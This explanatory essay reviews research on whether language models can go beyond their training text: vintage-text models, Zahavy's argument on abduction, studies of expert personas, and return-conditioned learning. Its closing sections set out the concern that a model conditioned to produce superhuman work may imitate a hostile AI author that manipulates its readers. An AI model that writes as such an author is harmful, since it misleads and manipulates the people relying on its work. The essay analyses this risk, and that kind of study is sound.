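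One of Liu's prompts, "The fire-wheel carriage is", uses a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese term for the train, which the model had never read about. The model continued that the carriage gets its name from the force of fire. This is a sensible guess from the words, in the style of a classical commentary, but it doesn't show any idea of what a train is.

### Leaks from later years

An earlier version of Liu's model continued the same prompt with "what is now called a train". Liu had meant that model's training text to stop at 1840 too, but it included much later books. The program that dated the books searched their opening lines for the name of a dynasty, so it placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

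English models have the same problem. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed. According to Levine and colleagues, it can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that the library had dated by the year they began.

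Luo and colleagues also asked the vintage models about individual events. Even by a lenient standard, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But the version of talkie trained to answer questions correctly explained and dated only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the other models did far worse. A model that can't recall most of what it has read may also have read later text without showing it on such a test. For the Einstein test, one modern preface that mentions curved space could give away the idea the model is supposed to find.

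### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a vintage model could learn to program, although no author writing before 1931 had programmed a digital computer. They trained pairs of models with the same design, one on old text and the other on web text, which includes computer code. They showed each model a few Python functions and asked it to write a new one. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

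The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they slowly improved with more training computation. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

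Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model is likely to write near-copies of the examples, and in 100 attempts, one copy could contain the right change by luck. The slow improvement with scale is better evidence that models can learn something from the examples, though the examples supply the Python.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

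In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack something that scientific invention requires. He starts from a letter by Einstein that describes discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces what follows from them and compares the results with experience.

Zahavy describes the steps using the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, such as using Newton's law to calculate where Mars will be next month. Induction finds a rule in many observed cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new axioms.

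Zahavy argues by elimination, using general relativity as his example. Einstein couldn't have found the theory by induction, because there was almost no data pointing to it. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its only known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Einstein couldn't have deduced his axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that he must have made a jump, and thinks he did so through thought experiments that drew on physical sensation. He thinks an AI system would need a "world model", a simulation of the physical world, to do the same.

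The point about scarce data is an objection to the theory that discovery is compression, the search for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. It also applies to next-token prediction, since lowering the log loss is the same as compressing the text better. Suppose general relativity takes 1,000 more bits to write down than Newton's theory but saves 100 bits by predicting Mercury's orbit. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the best compressor of the astronomical tables would keep Newton's theory and store Mercury's shift as an exception.

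But Einstein had more than the tables. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity doesn't let any influence travel faster than light. Physicists wrote about this conflict before 1911, so a model trained on their papers would have the same clue. The shortage of measurements therefore doesn't show that the text contained too little information.

The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports two concessions that narrow Zahavy's claim. He accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He thinks they can't do "manipulative abduction", which means inventing a cause for which language has no template yet. He also accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. Since one of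 the most important assumptions was in print by 1907, a model might pass Hassabis's 1911 test mostly by deduction, without making the jump that Zahavy has in mind.

The argument is weakest where it moves from Einstein to language models. Even if Einstein reached his axioms by imagining what a falling person feels, that doesn't rule out reaching them from written descriptions of falling bodies, together with the arguments physicists had already published. It is also hard to say when language has "no template" for an idea, because most new ideas recombine old ones to some extent.

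*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) agrees that many discoveries come from abduction, but proposes a way for language models to make them. A discovery is by definition absent from the training text, so it must come from the probability that a model gives to statements it has never encountered. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the total probability of unseen facts at roughly the share of observations that record a fact seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 observations record such facts, about 20% of the probability should go to facts not yet recorded. Hallucinations come from the same source, and the paper shows that its description of where discoveries lie doesn't fully separate them from discoveries. A model has to guess to make discoveries, so it needs some way to tell which guesses are good.

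### Models too small to settle the question

Vintage models can't yet test Zahavy's claim, because they fail at much easier tasks than inventing axioms. Luo and colleagues gave several base models multiple-choice questions from school science tests, on which guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 is the model Hla built for *Machina Mirabilis*, as it was before its later training.

| Base model | Text ends | Parameters | Easy questions | Hard questions |
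|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the hard questions, so its failure to derive relativity tells us very little about what old text contains. The modern wording and subjects of the questions explain some of the gap between models trained on old text and those trained on modern text. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between talkie and a twin trained on the web.

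Old text is also a handicap because it is full of transcription errors and scarce. All of it comes from scans of printed pages, and conventional software makes many mistakes when transcribing them. With the same amount of computation, models trained on these transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. There is also far less old text than modern text. Llama 3 was trained on up to 58 times as many tokens as talkie and nearly 700 times as many as Hla's model.

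Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, a new set of tests still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie as its vintage model.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked models 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question asks for an answer that suits a particular kind of writer and date, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. The study first scored open models on whether they gave the real historical answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained counterpart and 10.8% for a modern model with 72 billion parameters.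 But when models had to write the answers themselves, those trained only on historical text couldn't compete with commercial systems. So the model that best predicted the period's text wasn't the best at imitating it, though the commercial systems are also much larger and have had much more training of other kinds.

### Open problems that AI has solved

Large modern systems are much better evidence of what AI can discover. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) mention two mathematical results in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*. An internal OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. The construction was hard to understand at first,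 but others later explained it in geometric terms.

That October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematical problems it had received. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

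These results show that a system that learned from human text can find things people haven't found. They don't establish that prediction alone is enough, because developers also trained such systems with rewards.

They are also consistent with much of Zahavy's argument, since he had already granted that language models would master deduction. Hassabis had made a similar distinction in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*. He wanted systems that could invent conjectures as well as prove existing ones, and asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go. But the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is harder to describe as pure deduction. Somebody has to think of a counterexample before anyone can check it, and nobody can tell from the conjecture where to look.

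Shalyt and colleagues conclude from such cases that a lack of creativity isn't what limits AI. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. Relativity belongs to the last group, in which AI had discovered nothing as of July 2026. They think new ideas are easy to come up with, and the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work, such as the decade Einstein spent on relativity. The best physicists make such judgments by a "gut feeling" that they rarely write down, so a model has little text to learn it from.

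This explanation doesn't assume that models are especially bad at conceptual leaps. Like published proofs, the training text mainly records the results of its authors' skill. Rewards are also harder to supply than in mathematics, because a program can check a proof quickly, but it may take years to make an observation that decides whether a new theory of gravity is right.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, as well as on historical discoveries. In an artificial world, the researchers know that there is a simple law to find and that no book mentions it. If systems could find such laws but still produced no new principles in real physics, part of the reason might be that the remaining physical theories are too complex to find or too hard to test.

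## Asking a model to write as a genius or a superintelligence

A user can ask a model to continue a text by someone better than the authors it learned from. Researchers call this conditioning, which means changing what a model writes by changing the text it has to continue. For example, a user can start a prompt with "You are a brilliant mathematician" or "The superintelligence replied", even if no such author exists.

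### Sutskever's imaginary person

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested asking a smart enough network what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought the network could probably extrapolate how one would behave. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, because a network has to infer the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind what people do to predict them well. It should then be able to guess how someone with different characteristics would act, even someone with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

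A new combination of existing traits is easier to imagine than one trait at a level no one has reached. A model could plausibly write as a chemist with a lawyer's care, because plenty of text shows what chemists know and how carefully lawyers choose their words. But it has no examples of how someone with twice Einstein's insight would think about gravity.

A commenter under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* proposed a similar request that uses dates. Developers would train a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each preceded by its date and title, and then give it titles and dates from 2020. Another commenter objected that earlier papers don't determine what later ones report, such as the properties of a newly discovered bacterium. A third mentioned Darwin, who saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly deduced that a moth with a very long proboscis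 must exist. Piecing together even a few later findings would lower the model's loss. But the model might still write fiction that someone could have written in 2010, rather than a real paper from 2020. Vintage models now allow this kind of test, though they are still too small for a failure to mean much.

Skeptics reply that every superintelligence in a model's training text is a person's invention, so a model that continues the words of a superintelligence will at best predict what people think one would say. Vinge's editor made the same objection to his story. On this view, learning to predict people doesn't prepare a model to predict a superintelligence, just as it wouldn't prepare a model to predict aliens who think differently from us.

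### Working out who the author is

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely author, and that these inferences affect what it writes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly describes a prompted model as inferring the circumstances most likely to have produced the prompt, then predicting what would come next in those circumstances.

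Suppose 10% of the people who write about some kind of question are experts, who answer correctly 80% of the time. The other 90% are right 30% of the time. A perfect predictor with no information about the author, sampled at temperature one, will be right 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 35% of the time. If the prompt establishes that an expert is writing, this rises to 80%. The prompt raises accuracy by stopping the model from predicting the other authors' answers, without adding any information about the subject.

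Most prompts provide weaker evidence. If p is the probability that the author is an expert, the chance of a right answer is 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose experts are twice as likely as other people to write "I am an expert". The phrase then doubles the odds that the author is an expert from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises p from 10% to only 18%. A record of right answers can be much stronger evidence, because each one multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

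| What the model knows about the author | Probability of an expert | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 35% |
| The author wrote "I am an expert" | 18% | 39% |
| The author's last three answers were right | 68% | 64% |
| The author's last five answers were right | 94% | 77% |
| A reliable label identifies an expert | 100% | 80% |

Mistakes have the opposite effect. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, so a good predictor that continues a text full of errors should write more errors, even if it could do better.

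In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander retells a story from janus about a user who asked a language model a question and got a dumb answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and got a smart answer. According to Alexander, the model was at first trying to complete a text about the question, not to answer it. The story fits the table well, since most people who write about a question don't answer it brilliantly. It doesn't show that the second answer was better than a knowledgeable person's would be.

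### Beyond the best author

Nothing in this example supports a score above 80%. No author in the data is right 95% of the time, so if the prompt describes one, a predictor could reasonably treat the description as an exaggeration about an ordinary expert and stay at 80%, or treat it as fiction and do worse. Lowering the temperature might raise the score further if the experts' mistakes are scattered, as it did for the chess models, but that gain wouldn't depend on the prompt mentioning a genius.

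Sutskever's proposal could work if the model has learned skill as a scale that it can extend. Suppose authors who never check their answers are right 60% of the time, those who check once 80%, and those who check twice 90%. A model might learn that each check halves the errors. If it can also do the checking, it could write as an author who checks three times and be right 95% of the time, even though no author in the data checked more than twice.

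This works because the better author only does more of something the model has already learned to do. Great mathematicians may differ from good ones partly by trying more approaches and dropping bad ones sooner. But if a great mathematician succeeds because of an idea the others never had, a trend among the others doesn't contain that idea.

The model's own ability also limits what a prompt can achieve. If the model can solve only 60% of the questions, describing the author as an expert can't raise its score above 60%. On the other 40%, it can produce only surface imitation, so calling the author a genius would change only the style of its answers.

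### A chess model's estimate of skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a network can learn to estimate an author's skill without labels. Karvonen trained two networks, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million Lichess games. Like ChessFormer, they were trained only to predict the next character in a record of the moves.

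Karvonen then trained a simple classifier to tell from the larger network's internal numbers whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random parameters, so training had made the players' strength considerably easier to read from the network.

To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the network's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference to the internal numbers makes the network predict a stronger player, and subtracting it makes the network predict a weaker one. Each version played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began normally, and others after 20 random moves. The table shows the networks' scores, counting a draw as half a win.

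| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

We would expect the large gains after random moves if the network infers the players' skill from their moves. Twenty random moves look like terrible players made them, and the classifier labeled 99.4% of such games low-skill. The network apparently then predicted terrible moves, though it could play better. Raising its estimate of the players' skill recovered much of the lost strength.

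From a normal start, raising the estimate helped much less. Karvonen suggests that the network was already playing about as well as it could, because the average game in its training data was rated 1690, above the network's own level. A score of 72.3% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1470, which fits this explanation, though the two ratings use different scales. The limit here was the predictor ceiling rather than the author ceiling.

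When Karvonen raised the network's estimate of skill too far, the network wrote illegal moves and random characters. The estimate seems to have been meaningful only near the values it had in training. This is evidence against the simplest way of extending the scale, but it doesn't properly test Sutskever's idea, which requires a network that can play better than anyone in its data, because Karvonen's networks couldn't yet play as well as the average player in theirs.

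### Telling a model that it is an expert

Researchers have tested prompts that assign a role, or persona, on much larger models, with mostly disappointing results on factual questions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on open models from four families, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. The prompts included "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer". No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than other roles.

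Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy significantly, but that methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than picking at random. The gain in hindsight is weak evidence of hidden expertise, because if a model guessed at random among four options under each of 162 roles, at least one guess would almost always be right.

Expert roles can also lower accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that very short descriptions of an expert lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and long ones lowered it to 66.3%. In one example, they asked a small model for the probability that two dice total at least three. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. In the role of a mathematics expert, it began by adding 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes. They suggest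 that describing an expert shifts the model towards following instructions, which interferes with recalling what it learned from prediction.

The same roles made models better at writing, formatting and extracting information from a text. In science and engineering, another model gave higher scores to answers written in an expert role, but Hu and colleagues attribute this to a more structured format rather than new knowledge. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored higher on reasoning, coding and science with every role, whether or not the role matched the subject. If a model programs better in the role of a poet, the improvement can't come from predicting an expert programmer.

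In open-ended work, a role has larger effects. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected requests in which real users had assigned a role, and gave each request to eight models with and without the role. A judging model scored both sets of answers against the same checklist. The role raised scores for expert depth by 18 to 20 percentage points in four Qwen models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but made almost no difference in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3. It also lowered all eight models' scores for following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 points.

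Seven of the eight models also scored higher for correctness, which seems to conflict with the multiple-choice results. The tasks were different, since an answer of several paragraphs leaves more room to choose what to cover. But the judging model didn't look anything up, so it may have scored confident detail as accurate. Ji and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a model in the role of a cardiologist, which writes a more expert guideline on heart failure but includes a made-up reference. They also cite earlier evaluations, including a 2025 one by Basil and colleagues, in which roles had small, hard-to-predict effects on test accuracy.

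*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. The overall differences were small, and the roles mostly changed how the models communicated. They helped most with advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. *Principled Personas* (2025) is more favorable. It found that expert roles often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally hurt performance. But irrelevant details in the description, such as a name or a color, frequently made even the largest models perform worse. An ideal predictor wouldn't change its answer to a physics question much after learning the author's name, so these models are far from ideal at inferring who is writing.

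These tests also don't test Sutskever's claim well, because developers had already trained the models to act as capable assistants. Alexander describes ChatGPT as a predictor trained with rewards to play a single character, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If that character already answers as well as the model can, "You are an expert" adds no useful information about the author. In the example with the experts, such a model would start near 80% rather than 35%. The prompt could help a base model more, since a base model would otherwise predict an average author.

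Reliable labels do seem to help when a model has learned what they mean. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained first on documents with the source's web address at the top, then on documents without it. The models learned up to 33% faster, and prompting them with a suitable address improved their results further. The address was a reliable label because it always showed where the text had come from, whereas anyone can write "I am an expert".

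### Asking for a score that nobody reached

Researchers in robotics and game-playing have studied a more exact version of the request. They train a program to imitate recorded behavior, with each record labeled by its final score, and then ask it for a high score. Shlomi's idea of starting a chess game with the statement that White wins works the same way. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed what such a program can achieve. With unlimited data, it learns

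P(action | situation, score) = P(action | situation) × P(score | situation, action) / P(score | situation)

Following Bayes' rule, the program starts with how often people took an action and adjusts that frequency by how often the action led to the requested score.

The adjustment can't distinguish skill from luck. In one of their examples, a safe action always scores slightly less than 1, while a gamble has a small chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Suppose the safe action scores 0.9 and the gamble succeeds 10% of the time. A program that has to score 1 will always gamble, because nobody ever scored 1 by playing safe, and its average score will be 0.1. Asking a language model for the newsletter of an investor who made a tenfold profit in a year could go wrong in the same way, because many such investors got lucky with reckless bets.

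Luck matters less in a proof, because a valid step is always valid. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in tasks without chance, the program can learn the best possible strategy if the data contain the best possible score and the user asks for it. But the best scores may be extremely rare. In another of their examples, the people in the records make the right choice one time in ten, and a high score requires a long run of right choices. For a task of 20 steps, the program would need on the order of 10 billion records.

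A program that learns only from final scores also can't, in general, combine the good parts of different records. Suppose some people begin a task well but always finish it badly, while others start from a different point and always finish well. Someone who judged each step separately could combine the good beginning with the good ending. The program may not, because no good beginning in its records ever led to a good result. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the method is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the best trajectories in the dataset", where a trajectory is one complete record.

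If nobody ever reached the requested score, P(score | situation) is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the data don't determine an answer. A real network will still produce an action, because it has learned a general relation between scores and actions rather than a separate rule for each score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that the network may use low-scoring records to learn about high scores. But they have no guarantee for scores outside the data, and in their experiments the programs failed even when high scores were possible but very rare. In one simulation, where the records came from a random walk and reaching the goal meant crossing a ring that reduced the score, the programs never learned to achieve a positive score.

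Sutskever's claim is therefore mainly a prediction about how well large networks generalize. In a later interview with Patel, he said they might generalize inadequately, which could help explain why models do better on tests than in actual use. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) adds that he expected the age of scaling to give way to another age of research from about 2026. He was discussing models trained with rewards, so he wasn't retracting what he had said about prediction, but his remarks make the extrapolation look less certain.

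### When the likeliest author is an AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the most detailed analysis of such requests. It considers a predictor with a good general model of the world, which treats a prompt as text that somebody wrote, not as a fact. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with "Unfortunately, there is no single solution". When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, GPT-3.5 wrote a more confident-sounding introduction. It promised a full solution and described how the report would present it, but did not contain one.

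Prompting with a future date has a similar problem. The model may treat the text as recent writing with a false date. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even in text with a future date. A related model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, but not the same articles with earlier dates. These results are messy, since the model might classify an article as inauthentic when it is dated 2050 and as authentic again when it is dated 2100. Still, they suggest that the forum proposal could easily produce papers like those from 2010, but dated 2020. Developers could make a real forecast more likely by training the model on texts in the order they were written, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. They could also attach the true date and web address to every document.

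If the prompt does get the model to treat the work as real and extraordinary, the model has to infer who could have produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess, for example, would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022.

The same reasoning applies to writing. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 probability that an AI system far more capable than people wrote a given document. Such a system would produce an excellent proof 10% of the time, and a human author would do so 1% of the time. After reading an excellent proof, the predictor would raise the probability of an AI author to only 0.1%. Now suppose the proof is so good that a human author would produce it once in 10 million attempts, while the AI system would still produce it 10% of the time. The probability of an AI author is then 99%.

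This weakens the skeptics' objection. A predictor asked for superhuman work can predict, within the limits of its own ability, what a real AI system would write, instead of imitating a superintelligence from a novel. Future models will also train on real examples, such as the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026, so the best author in their training data may no longer be human.

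The main concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that an AI author could have goals that people wouldn't want it to have. If the model predicts that a hostile AI system probably wrote the solution to alignment, it will try to write what that system would have written, including anything meant to manipulate the reader. This is dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

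The paper considers prompts that make an AI author less likely, for example by describing a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. None of these prompts rules out an AI author, because a sufficiently capable AI system could have faked whatever evidence the prompt contains. The paper concludes that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond what any conceivable group of people could do, though a model might well be able to write something better.

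Asking for more than the model can do has no benefit, whether or not the author is dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends trying a series of prompts that describe less and less likely achievements, measuring the results, and stopping when the results no longer improve. A model that can solve 60% of a set of problems will do no better when asked to write as a superintelligence than as an expert, but the superintelligence prompt makes it more likely to predict a hostile AI.

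A model can infer more about an author from the first half of a great mathematician's proof than from a title or a claim of genius. The half-proof is hard to fake, so a predictor that can follow it should expect an equally good second half. A weaker predictor may recognize from the notation and style that the author is exceptional but still be unable to predict what she proves next.
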